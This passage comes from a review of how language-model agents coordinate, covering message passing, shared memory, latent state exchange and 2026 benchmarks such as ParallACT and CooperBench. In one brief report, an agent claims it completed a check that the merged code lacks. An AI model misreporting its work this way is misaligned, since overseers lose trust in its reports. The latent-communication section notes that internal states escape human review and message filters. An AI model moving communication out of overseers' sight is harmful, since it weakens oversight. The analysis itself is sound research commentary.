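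AgentPrune also increased input tokens in all 20 combinations of task and layout. It adds a final agent that reads all the other agents' output, which used more tokens than removing connections saved. A count of the text passed between agents can miss this increase. GPTSwarm had the worst failure. In a chain of agents, it cut a link that the later agents depended on, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 86 points.

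These teams ran on small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the differences between methods might be clearer with stronger models. Still, comparing them with random deletion is a fair test of whether learning the connections is worthwhile, and four of the five methods didn't clearly do better. On one of the programming benchmarks, the full team did no better than a single agent, so a method could remove most of the team there without hurting performance.

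Stopping earlier seems to save more tokens. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight agents each read from two randomly chosen peers in every round. With GPT-4o-mini, they averaged 77.3% over five benchmarks after three rounds and 76.9% after fourteen. Three rounds used 12,400 tokens per question and fourteen used 57,400, about 4,100 per round in both cases. An adapted version of AgentPrune scored 76.3% over fourteen rounds and saved no tokens compared with random peers.

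Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on three of the benchmarks with other models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, which did better on each benchmark with three rounds. GPT-4.1 was an exception, as its score on GSM8K fell from 96.0% to 91.3%. Every scheme in these comparisons was sparse, so they don't show whether two peers are as good as seven. *HCP-MAD* (2026) also found that larger debates bring limited gains while using many more tokens.

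### When each agent has only part of the data

Connections may be easy to remove in a debate because no agent depends on another for facts. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks where agents do depend on each other for facts. It split each task's data evenly among 2 to 100 agents, so that no agent could solve the task alone, and required every agent to submit the complete answer. The 30 tasks ranged from finding the largest number, where one agent can collect everyone's partial result, to sorting a list, where any agent may need data from any other.

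The agents communicated by one-to-one messages, by broadcast or through shared files. They worked in rounds, and anything an agent sent or wrote in one round reached the others in the next. The table gives the percentage of agents that submitted the right answer, averaged over all tasks and group sizes.

| Model | One-to-one | Broadcast | Shared files |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9 | 40.4 | 31.5 |
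| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

No method was best for every model. DeepSeek did slightly better with broadcast, and the other two did better with one-to-one messages. With GPT-OSS, agents wrote a quarter as many tokens with broadcast as with one-to-one messages, but Liu and colleagues did not count the tokens that agents read. An agent writes a broadcast once and every recipient reads it, so the count leaves out most of the tokens that broadcast uses.

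Splitting the data among agents lowered accuracy far more than the choice of channel did. On the hardest tasks, a single GPT-OSS agent with all the data for a two-agent task was right 80% of the time, while two agents with half the data each were right 41% of the time. With all the data for a fifty-agent task, a single agent was right 27% of the time, while the group of fifty was never right.

Liu and colleagues' evidence only partly supports their conclusion that agents exchange information well enough but fail to combine it. They classified about 300 runs, of which 153 succeeded. In 112 runs, agents answered before hearing from enough of the others. One agent contacted 28 of 100 agents and then submitted 208, when the answer was 114. That is at least partly a failure to gather information, although the agent also misjudged how much it needed. In 90 runs, the agents ended with different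 answers. The clearest failures to combine information are the 86 runs in which agents had all the data and still got the answer wrong, for instance 619 instead of 620. A run could fall into more than one group.

They also point out that on the easiest tasks, 88% of DeepSeek's answers were close to correct but only 62% were exactly correct. This gap can't settle the question, because a close answer could come from an agent that had all the data and made a small mistake, or from one that lacked a few agents' data.

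The hub's reading load mattered here too. On tasks such as finding the largest number, agents often sent their results to a single agent without being told to, and this worked well. On the hardest tasks, such a leader reduced performance because it had more data than it could handle. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may calculate more reliably or wait longer before answering.

### Hearing other agents while working

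In Silo-Bench and in debates, agents receive each other's messages only between rounds. *AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested letting them receive messages while they work. Four Claude Code agents answered 124 difficult questions about how large programs behave. A question counted as solved only if the answer contained all the required facts, about twelve per question.

The agents wrote in named threads and could mention each other, as people do in a workplace chat. To listen, an agent ran a command that waited for someone to mention the agent, then returned the message along with the contents of every thread. In the blocking version, the agent could not work while the command ran. In the passive version, which Ren and colleagues call passive awareness, the command ran in the background and the message appeared before the agent's next step.

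In both versions the agents first explored the code separately, then agreed on how to divide the question, worked on their parts, reviewed each other's findings and approved a joint answer.

| Set-up | Solved, Opus 4.6 | Solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cost per question, Opus 4.6 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One agent | 32.3% | 29.0% | $2.96 |
| One agent, best of six runs | 37.9% | 31.4% | $17.76 |
| Four agents, divided work only | 39.5% | 31.4% | $5.38 |
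| Four agents, blocking | 51.6% | 39.5% | $15.59 |
| Four agents, passive | 62.1% | 50.8% | $19.45 |

With Opus 4.6, passive listening solved 13 more questions than blocking and cost a quarter more. Ren and colleagues ran each set-up only once on the full set, but three repeats on 30 questions gave 63% to 67% for passive listening and 50% to 57% for blocking. The team of agents also beat a single agent running the newer Opus 4.8, which scored 57.2%. The comparison with six runs by one agent is less convincing because it takes the best run, and merging the six answers might be a stronger use of the same budget.

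The passive version also changed the instructions for one phase. Its agents posted discoveries as they made them, while agents in the blocking version stayed silent until the review. The gain therefore comes from posting and receiving messages during the work, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Answering one question about the storage program MinIO required evidence from a log that is off by default. In the blocking run, one agent tried to turn the log on, failed and didn't mention it. Another found the right setting but never proposed it. The team then agreed that no such log existed by default, and its answer contained 11 of the 16 required facts. In the passive run, an agent turned the log on and posted the records for everyone, and the answer contained all 16. On a question about the dashboard program Grafana, passive listening made no difference, because no agent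 in either run reached the required conclusion.

### When to tell everyone

The MinIO records helped because they reached agents that hadn't asked for them. A broadcast makes such chance matches possible because the sender doesn't have to guess who could use the information. In the shop example, a broadcast would reach D, the refunds-page agent that A didn't know about.

Sending a message to the whole group can also create common knowledge, in which each agent knows the news and knows that the others have it too. If A writes to B and C separately, B doesn't know that C has heard about the new price format, and might convert the pair back into a plain number to avoid breaking C's tests. If A tells both in a group chat, B can see that C received the same message, though not whether C has acted on it.

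Broadcasting gives agents more to read, can distract them and encourage conformity, and spreads a false claim to everyone at once. In the Opus 4.6 runs, agents with passive listening found 47 required facts that the blocking team had missed, but missed 23 that it had found. Ren and colleagues suspect that some messages distracted agents from useful work, though they didn't test this.

A rough calculation helps an agent decide whom to tell. A 400-token message that stays in the recipient's history for thirty model calls uses 12,000 input tokens. If missing the message would cause 200,000 tokens of rework, it is worth sending whenever the chance that the recipient needs it is above 6%. The chance is well above that for D, which calls the price function. It is probably lower for an agent that is translating the shop's help pages, and the message might also distract that agent.

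## Arguments for and against building on messages

If every agent worked from one shared store, Agent A wouldn't have to choose which agents to tell about `price(item)`. Many designers still prefer messages, and their oldest argument comes from a model of computation that predates today's agents by fifty years.

### Private state and the actor model

Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger proposed the actor model in *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (1973). An actor is a program with an address and private data. In the form that later became standard, an actor that receives a message can send messages to actors whose addresses it knows, create new actors, and change how it will handle its next message. It can't read or change another actor's data.

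Letting one actor own a piece of data prevents a common fault of shared memory. Suppose an online shop has ten mugs in stock and two programs each sell one. Both read 10, subtract one and write 9, although only eight mugs are left. If a stock actor owns the number, each program sends it a request to subtract one. The actor handles one request at a time, so the number ends at 8.

The argument assumes that each piece of data has one owner, that others can change it only by asking the owner, and that the owner handles requests one at a time. Language-model agents meet these conditions for their conversation histories but often not for their work. Agents A and B can have private histories and still edit the same file. A harness could restore the guarantee by assigning each file to one agent, but B would then have to wait for A whenever it needed a change in A's files.

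Ownership also prevents only conflicts in which agents overwrite each other's work. In the price example, A edits the function and B edits the invoice page, so neither overwrites the other, but the invoice is still wrong.

### What a message makes explicit

Suppose the harness requires a `currency` field in every request for an invoice. If A leaves the field out, the check fails, and the developer learns that invoices depend on it. With a shared store, B might happen to find the currency in a settings file. The invoice then works, but nobody has recorded the dependency, and the page breaks when someone moves the setting.

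Developers can write instructions for subagents similarly. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe a delegation prompt as a "four-field contract" with an objective, an output, tools and boundaries. In their example, a subagent must find out why a schedule is out of date and return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. It may not edit anything, and it stops after twelve minutes or when it finds one testable cause.

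The weakness of this argument is that a language model rarely stops when a detail is missing. An ordinary function raises an error if the caller omits a required argument, but a model given a brief that doesn't specify a currency will probably pick one and continue. Ordinary code therefore has to check for missing fields, and it can only check for those a developer already knew were necessary.

Messages are harder to replace when the agents have different owners. The shop and the company that calculates its taxes are unlikely to open their databases to each other's agents. The shop can instead send a message with a country and an amount and get back the tax, and neither side sees anything else. This supports using messages between the two companies, but not inside either one. Even between companies, A2A relies on a stored task record for the results of longer work.

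Messages can also keep an agent's context short. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) points out that every file read and every half-finished thought stays in the context window, which slows responses and raises costs. An agent that receives only a brief starts without this accumulated material. However, the sender chooses what goes into the brief and may not know what the receiver needs, whereas an agent with a searchable store can look for the information itself.

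### Cognition's case against messages

In June 2025 Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the essay's two principles. The first is to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", where a trace is the record of everything an agent has read, done and been told. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

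In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan retold his example of building a Flappy Bird clone. A lead agent asks one subagent for a background with green pipes and another for the bird. The background comes out looking like a Mario game, and the bird looks like it belongs to another game. Both subagents followed their briefs, but neither brief specified a visual style, so each subagent had to choose one.

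The argument against building on messages is that agents make many choices that they never write down and that other agents' work has to fit, while a message contains only what its sender thought worth including. Sending more messages would help only if someone noticed there was a choice to report.

Even when subagents receive full traces, two working at the same time can't see each other's unfinished decisions. Yan therefore preferred agents that work one after another, each with the full history. On long tasks, that history outgrows the context window. Cognition trained a separate model to compress it, but a compressed history also leaves things out, so the original objection still applies, though less severely.

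The best reply is that a good sender could include the missing decisions. Yan partly accepted this. He told jxnl.co that good human engineers keep track of what their colleagues know, and he thought models would need to become more intelligent to do the same. On this view, the problem lies partly with the models of 2025 rather than with messages themselves. By May 2026, *How Agents Manage Other Agents* counted direct messages between agents among the once-fragile patterns that better models had made practical. The evidence in Yan's essay was also thin, since it consisted of what LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* calls "a few toy examples".

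### Anthropic's research system

The day after Yan's essay, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes a system that did much of what he advised against. A lead agent plans a search and starts three to five subagents in parallel, and each returns a condensed report. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. This gain is relative, so it could be a rise from about 20% to 38% or from about 50% to 95%.

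One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team of agents divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. The programmer Simon Willison had been sceptical of such systems, but in *Anthropic* (2025), his note on the article, he wrote that the article had changed his mind.

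According to Anthropic, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Much of the multi-agent system's advantage may therefore come from reading more, and the published comparison doesn't include a single agent with the same token budget. Anthropic would answer that separate context windows let the system read more, since one window held only 200,000 tokens.

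Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Subagents that look up the board members of different companies make few decisions that have to match, and the lead agent can easily fix a name in the wrong format. Cognition's business is coding, and Anthropic said that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating with each other in real time.

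### What the two companies have said since

Yan revised his position in April 2026. Cognition says a narrower kind of multi-agent system now works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". This means several agents can advise on the code, but only one changes it at a time.

One of Cognition's designs goes against the principle of sharing full traces. Devin writes a change, a separate agent reviews it without seeing Devin's history, and Devin then uses that history to decide which reported bugs to fix. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of Yan's follow-up, reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, 58% of them severe. Cognition's explanation is that models reason less well over long contexts, and that a reviewer without the original instructions is freer to question them. ZenML gives no figures for a reviewer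 that sees the history, so the benefit of withholding it remains unmeasured.

Cognition does share the history when a small, cheap model asks a stronger one for help. The small model sends its entire context, and Cognition found that the small model should ask broad questions, such as what to do next. A plausible reading of the two designs is that an agent needs the earlier decisions to build on them, but may do better without them if its job is to find mistakes.

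Cognition also has a manager agent that splits large jobs among several Devins, each working on its own virtual machine. That is hard to reconcile with single-threaded writing, unless the parts are separate enough that each has only one writer. According to ZenML, Cognition still hasn't solved how one of these agents should report a discovery that ought to change the others' work. Cognition dismisses free negotiation among large groups of agents as mostly a distraction.

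Anthropic has become more cautious about using multi-agent designs for ordinary projects. In January 2026 it warned that some teams had spent months on such designs, only to find that better prompting of a single agent worked equally well (quoted in panicdev, 2026, *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*). It said that multi-agent designs usually use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent (reported in Coleman, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*). In October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised developers to consider merging subagents back into the main agent and loading instructions and tools only when needed. One unnamed customer roughly doubled its speed this way (reported in Cornelißen, 2026, *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*).

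Anthropic has also run much larger teams. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents that worked on one codebase and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents had needed 11 days and three times as many output tokens. However, the later team had a head start because it received 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

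In both projects, many agents wrote at the same time, which Cognition's rule would forbid. The projects probably succeeded partly because they had an unusually good way to detect conflicts. The program Lean checks every step of a proof, and a compiler can be tested by whether it builds Linux. There is no similar test for whether the bird in a Flappy Bird clone matches the pipes.

### Relays and records

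When agents report only to a lead, one agent's finding has to pass through the lead to reach another. In Anthropic's example of a code review, a security subagent finds a login flaw that also matters to the subagent studying the program's architecture. The lead has to recognise the connection and pass on the right details, which are often lost after several such handoffs.

If each handoff keeps a given detail with probability $p$, and the losses are independent, the chance that it survives $h$ handoffs is

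$$P(\text{detail survives}) = p^h$$

If each handoff independently has a 95% chance of preserving a detail, the detail survives two handoffs about 90% of the time and six about 74%. Real losses are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that doesn't recognize why a detail matters will tend to cut it every time.

This is an argument against relaying, not against messages in general. The security subagent could write directly to the architecture subagent, or it could save its full report in a file and send the lead only the location. Anthropic's 2025 article recommends using files this way for some kinds of output, to avoid a "game of telephone", a comparison Yan also makes.

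Messages also leave no single record that an agent can correct. Suppose A tells five agents that `price(item)` returns a pair, and later changes the function to return three values. Five conversations now contain the old description, and A has to write to all five agents again. An agent that joins afterwards has received neither message. With a shared file, A would change one line. *Agent Design Is Still Hard* (Ronacher, 2025) calls a shared file system an important building block for agents.

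A designer can save every message in a log that new agents read when they join. That helps, but a log every agent can read is a form of shared state, and someone still has to work out which entries are out of date.

### Passing model states instead of text

Text is a slow way for one model to pass on what it has worked out, because the sender produces a message one token at a time and the receiver has to process all of it before continuing. In latent communication, the sender instead passes on some of its model's internal activations.

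A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, then transforms the list in a series of layers. The output of each layer is a hidden state. From the last hidden state, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The model also stores numbers called keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process earlier tokens again.

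Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of 18 methods, sorts them mainly by which of these the sender passes on. A method called CIPHER sends a weighted average of embeddings. If A's model gives a 60% probability to "EUR" and 40% to "USD", A sends

$$e = 0.6\,e_{\text{EUR}} + 0.4\,e_{\text{USD}}$$

If A had sent text, it would have written only one of the two, and B would have had no sign that A was unsure. Other methods send hidden states, which also reflect how the model has processed the surrounding text. A third group of methods sends the KV cache, which lets the receiver continue as if it had read the sender's text itself.

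Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this third kind in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, using teams of Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Only the last agent writes text. Each of the others feeds its final hidden state back into the model as the next input, repeats this for a set number of steps, and passes the resulting KV cache to the next agent. On nine benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and programming, accuracy was up to 14.6% higher than with a single model or a team that exchanged text. The teams produced 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and finished about four times faster. The speedup is a better measure of the savings than the token count, because the hidden steps take computation but produce no tokens.

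Liu also argues for latent communication on theoretical grounds, since a token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state has room for more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the advantage of latent communication, because the state may not contain that much useful information and, as Liu acknowledges, a message has many tokens. A 400-token message has room for about 6,400 bits. If two agents run the same model, the KV cache contains nothing beyond what is in the full trace, because the receiver could rebuild the cache by reading the same text. Passing the cache saves that reading. It also keeps details that a short message would leave out, which addresses part of Yan's complaint.

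The method has a high price. The numbers in one model have no set meaning in another, so the agents must run the same model or have some way to translate between models. The designer also needs access to the model's internals, which the companies that sell the leading models generally don't give their customers. And the states can be large. With $L$ layers, $H$ key-value heads per layer, $d$ numbers per head and $b$ bytes per number, the cache takes up

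$$\text{bytes per token} = 2\,L\,H\,d\,b$$

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. For Qwen3-8B, with 36 layers, eight heads, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, this comes to 147,456 bytes per token. A 10,000-token conversation takes about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with 40 kilobytes as text.

People also can't read these states. If the invoice is wrong, nobody can check whether A mentioned the currency, and a filter like the one that screens messages in Claude Code would have no text to screen. Liu recommends latent communication for intermediate steps between closely linked agents, and text wherever people need to oversee the exchange.

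*Beyond Text-Passing* (2026), a workshop paper, also describes text as a bottleneck but proposes a remedy that people could inspect. Its agents would share a world model (a typed record of the current situation, with rules that must always hold), a graph of which results depend on which, and a budget that limits how much each agent can use. In the shop, one rule might be that every page calling `price(item)` must accept the type it returns. The system could then reject A's change until B had updated the invoice page. The paper presents this as a blueprint. Writing the rules would probably be the difficult part, because someone would have to know in advance that the return type mattered, just as with required message fields.

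### Are messages and shared memory equivalent?

Programmers had a similar argument about operating systems in the 1970s. Lauer and Needham's *On the Duality of Operating System Structures* (1979) concluded that neither messages nor shared memory was better, because each part of a message-based system has a counterpart in a shared-memory system.

| With messages | With shared memory |
| :- | :- |
| A process owns some data and handles requests in turn | A lock protects the data, and only certain procedures may change it |
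| Send a request and wait for the reply | Call a procedure |
| Send a request, do other work, then collect the reply | Start a procedure in parallel, then collect its result |
| Leave some requests in the queue until conditions allow them | Wait until another procedure signals that conditions have changed |

A programmer could use these pairs to rewrite a program from one style into the other without changing its logic. The program would run equally fast in either style if the system implemented both sets of operations equally well. Lauer and Needham therefore thought the choice should depend on the machine, not the application.

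Much of this carries over to agents. Claude Code's inboxes are files, and the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem used one database for instructions, tasks and notes. Agents could also share `interfaces.md` through messages, by sending requests to read or change an entry to a small program that controls the file. The equivalence also weakens some arguments on both sides, because a system with shared memory can prevent the mug-count error with a lock, and a system with messages can keep a record by saving them.

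But the equivalence assumes that reading takes little computation. A conventional program can read a shared number quickly and discard it. An agent adds whatever it reads to its history and must process it again on later calls. Suppose the shop's interfaces change 40 times in a day, each description takes 50 tokens, and B depends on three of them. If B receives a message about every change, it adds 2,000 tokens to its history. If it looks up only the three it needs, it adds 150. But B may not know when to look, and 20 checks at 60 tokens each would add another 1,200. Which method uses fewer tokens depends on how often things change and how well the agents can guess which changes matter to which agents.

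It also assumes that a program reads a value correctly and responds to it the same way every time. A model may misread a sentence, or give it less weight in a long file than in a new message. In Lauer and Needham's systems, the code determines when a program sends or reads something. An agent often decides this during the run, so changing the channel can change its behaviour. On the same Silo-Bench tasks, for example, GPT-OSS agents were right more often with one-to-one messages than with shared files. The duality is therefore a good guide to what a designer can build, but not to how well agents will use it.

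### Microsoft's move from AutoGen to Agent Framework

Microsoft built AutoGen around messages and its successor, Agent Framework, around a graph. The company's *AutoGen to Microsoft Agent Framework Migration Guide* describes a change more limited than a rejection of messages. AutoGen combines an event-driven core with ready-made teams of agents, while Agent Framework centres on a workflow, in which each step runs when its inputs are ready and typed data travels along the graph's connections.

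AutoGen already had a graph feature called GraphFlow, but its connections determined only which agent acted next, and every message went to all the agents. In the new workflows, agents still send messages, but only along connections the developer has specified in advance. If the graph connects the price step to the invoice step, the invoice step gets A's result and the help-page translator doesn't. D's refunds page doesn't get it either, unless the developer knew to connect it.

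The guide's reasons are mostly practical. According to the guide, the teams behind AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's other agent toolkit, built Agent Framework together and drew on lessons from real use. A workflow can pause for a person's answer, and it can save its progress and resume later. AutoGen's agent teams have neither feature built in. These are good reasons for a company to prefer a graph, especially for jobs that run for days, but they aren't evidence that agents solve more tasks that way. The guide also notes that early users would lose AutoGen's experimental way to run agents across several machines, because Agent Framework started with a single process and left distributed execution for later.

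## Experiments that give agents a message channel

Researchers can test whether messages help by running the same agents on the same tasks with and without a message channel. Four groups published such comparisons in 2026. Messages helped little when two agents had to change the same code, and they made no measurable difference to strong teams that already reported to a lead agent. Messages helped a few models a great deal when each agent held measurements that the others could use.

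### Two requests for the same code

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ParallACT, a benchmark for agents that work for different people on one codebase. Each of its 155 tasks has a real code repository and two requests, one from an existing benchmark and one that a second developer might have made. Two agents each receive one request and work in separate copies of the code. The researchers then combine the two sets of changes and test whether the result satisfies both requests.

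In 70 of the tasks the requests are complementary, like the price function and the invoice page: each agent writes its own part, and the parts have to fit together. In the other 85 they are contradictory, which means that both agents have to change the same code. One contradictory task concerns a function in the automation tool Ansible that checks whether a string is a valid variable name. Agent A has to make the rules stricter, and agent B has to add an option for names that contain dots. Working separately, they produce two versions:

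```python
def isidentifier(name):                       # A: new rules, no option
def isidentifier(name, allow_dotted=False):   # B: old rules, new option
```

A function with the new rules and the new option would satisfy both developers. Mediratta and colleagues made sure that every contradictory task has such a joint solution and that simply merging two separate solutions fails.

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 of the contradictory tasks and 35 of the complementary ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the combined code passed all the tests. Cost is the number of tokens, weighted roughly by price, relative to the number for a single agent given both requests.

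| Set-up | Contradictory: passed | Cost | Complementary: passed | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two agents, aware but with no channel | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two agents with free messaging | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Two agents with the best channel | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
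| B starts from A's finished code | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |

The fall from 62% to 16% isn't due to weak programming. On the contradictory tasks, the unaware agent A passed its own tests 68% of the time and agent B 92%, and at least one of them passed 98% of the time. Both therefore passed in

$$68\% + 92\% - 98\% = 62\%$$

of the tasks, which equals the single agent's success rate. Most of those pairs of working changes stopped working when combined. When the agents could run their own tests as they worked, both passed in 98% of the tasks, but the combined code still passed in only 38%.

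Mediratta and colleagues tried four channels. The agents either wrote freely or were instructed to announce their plans and read the other's at set checkpoints. Their messages went either into one shared file or into a separate inbox for each agent. Checkpoints with inboxes did best, at 32% and 77%.

Even that result is weak evidence that messages help. On 50 tasks, successes rose from 8 (16%) to 16 (32%). A difference this large would arise about 4% of the time if the channel had no effect (p = 0.039), but that figure doesn't correct for picking the best of four channels. Agents using the best channel also solved only three more contradictory tasks than agents that merely knew someone else was there. On the complementary tasks, their 20-point lead over unaware agents wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.065).

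The single hand-off, in which B starts from A's finished code, had a much clearer effect on the contradictory tasks (p < 0.001). It used about as many tokens as two agents unaware of each other, and about half as many as the best channel. On the complementary tasks, its gain over unaware agents was the same as the best channel's, and equally uncertain. The token counts don't reflect time, though, and with a hundred agents the last would have to wait for 99 others.

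Tests of three open-weight models, each run in two harnesses on all 155 tasks, give a firmer estimate of what messages add. Compared with agents that only knew about each other, free messaging raised average success from 19% to 24% on contradictory tasks and from 58% to 66% on complementary ones. Both gains are significant when the six combinations are pooled, but pooling counts each task six times, which overstates the evidence. The hand-off, in which agents take turns, reached 60% and 71%, almost the same as a single agent's 60% and 72%. Messages seem to help, more so when the agents only have to agree on an interface, but much less than taking turns does.

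### Messages that arrive too late

Opus agents sent messages in both directions in 94% of runs, and in about four out of five cases an agent sent its first message before it edited anything. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and they read only 21–23% before making their own first edit.

The harness contributed to this because it didn't insert messages into the recipient's conversation, so an agent had to run a command to check for them. Agents checked mainly at the start of their work, when the other agent had also just begun and had probably sent little, and at the end, when they had already written their code. Between 27% and 29% of messages arrived after the recipient had finished working, which probably accounts for most of the unread ones.

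In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had already tried the obvious remedy of pushing each message into the recipient's next prompt, but it wasn't enough. They wrote 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. Each agent knows it has a teammate but sees only its own assignment. The features are compatible, but in 77% of the tasks their reference solutions edit overlapping lines. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks when working in pairs, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features. Removing the message tool did not significantly change the success rate of any of the five models tested.

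Late reading therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a pushed message can also come too late.

In CooperBench, messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. These conflicts occur when two sets of edits overlap and the software can't combine them automatically. Agents told each other which files and lines they were editing and avoided overlapping edits. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. This is only a correlation, and agents that plan early may also be more careful in other ways.

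Agents can avoid overlapping edits and still write code that doesn't work. In one case, two agents agreed on line numbers but failed because they never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues call agreement on where to edit "spatial" coordination and agreement on what the code should do "semantic" coordination. Their agents were much better at spatial coordination than at semantic coordination.

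ParallACT's failures split the same way. On complementary tasks, 53% of failures involved changes that merged without conflict but used inconsistent names, function arguments or data structures. On contradictory tasks, the most common failure was a pair of changes that each worked alone but couldn't be combined, and 98% of those pairs produced a merge conflict. Assigning agents different lines can't prevent these conflicts if both requests require rewriting the same function.

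### Poor messages or poor follow-through

The two studies give different accounts of what goes wrong. Khatua and colleagues describe channels full of vague, badly timed and inaccurate messages. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating, and much of that communication was repetitive. In one run, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply, and both agents continued on their own assumptions.

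Mediratta and colleagues found that when Opus 4.8 agents had a message channel, 88% of their conversations on contradictory tasks and 76% on complementary tasks dealt with the code that both agents depended on. In 59% and 74% of them, respectively, the agents reached a concrete agreement, for example on a function's name or on who would edit it. Checkpoints made agreement more common. A language model labelled the conversations, and its labels matched a human's on 90% of a sample of 30.

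But agreement often didn't help. On contradictory tasks, 61% of the runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those passed. Sometimes both agents implemented the agreed design in the same function, with different variable names or import order. Sometimes each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the contested code, so neither wrote it.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed CooperBench runs by hand and found that most of the failures happened after the useful information had been sent. They attributed only 26% to poor communication. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In the remaining 32%, an agent hadn't done what it said it would. For example, one agent announced a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as complete, but the merged code didn't contain it.

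Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible for the 42%, because models learn to distrust claims they can't verify. That is sensible when a user might be misleading them, but here an agent can't inspect its partner's copy of the code, so it has to either trust what its partner says or ignore it. They haven't tested this explanation. They propose that agents paste the actual function signature or edit into the message, so that the recipient can build against it.

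Opus 4.8 is newer than any model in CooperBench, so better models may have improved the messages agents write more than how agents act on them. This can't be determined from the studies, because their tasks, message delivery and instructions also differed. CooperBench agents knew they were a team, while ParallACT agents had a neighbour working on "a related requirement".

Larger groups probably make these problems worse. On 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline would be expected anyway if each extra agent added another feature to get right. If each agent independently succeeded 83% of the time, both agents in a pair would succeed 69% of the time, all three in a group of three 57%, and all four in a group of four 47%. The measured decline is steeper, but the sample is small and comes from only three sets of features.

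### Naming an owner for the contested code

In another version of the ParallACT experiment, Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent a message channel and the exact text of the other agent's request. Success on contradictory tasks rose to 56%, from 32% with the best ordinary channel (p = 0.002). In 85% of these conversations, the agents named an owner for the contested code. The share of runs with merge conflicts fell from about two thirds to less than a fifth.

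Ownership works by changing what the other agent has to do. If A owns `isidentifier`, B sends A the requirement for dotted names and doesn't edit the function. B doesn't need to match A's variable names or guess how A will arrange the function, and there is nothing to merge because only one version exists.

Runs in which the agents named an owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. With 48 conversations in total, that is about 25 of 41 runs against 2 of 7, and the second group is too small for a firm comparison. Unlike agents with an ordinary channel, these agents were also told that both sets of changes would be merged and that both requirements had to hold afterwards, and they had a command that let them wait up to 90 seconds for a reply. Any of these differences could account for part of the rise in the pass rate from 32% to 56%.

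In 15% of the conversations, one agent implemented both requests and the other withdrew, which solves the conflict by going back to a single agent. The whole arrangement cost 2.74 times as much as one agent on the contradictory tasks, while the hand-off reached a similar 54% for 1.18 times as much. A hand-off also gives the code one owner at a time without negotiation.

Giving agent B a history of agent A's edits didn't improve the hand-off. When B could read the history as well as the current files, it overwrote A's work in 30% of hand-offs, up from 15%. According to the transcripts, B often mistook A's edits for a failed attempt at B's own request. Without the history, B sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it. For the open-weight models, the history lowered success on contradictory tasks from 60% to 53%. These results don't refute Yan of Cognition, who wanted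 agents to share full traces, because an edit history contains much less information. They suggest that an agent needs to know why someone made a change, and for whom, before a record of the change is useful.

Mediratta and colleagues chose every task in ParallACT because its requests interact. The results therefore show how agents handle conflicts, but not how often two agents in an ordinary codebase would run into one.

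### Messages to a lead that already gets the results

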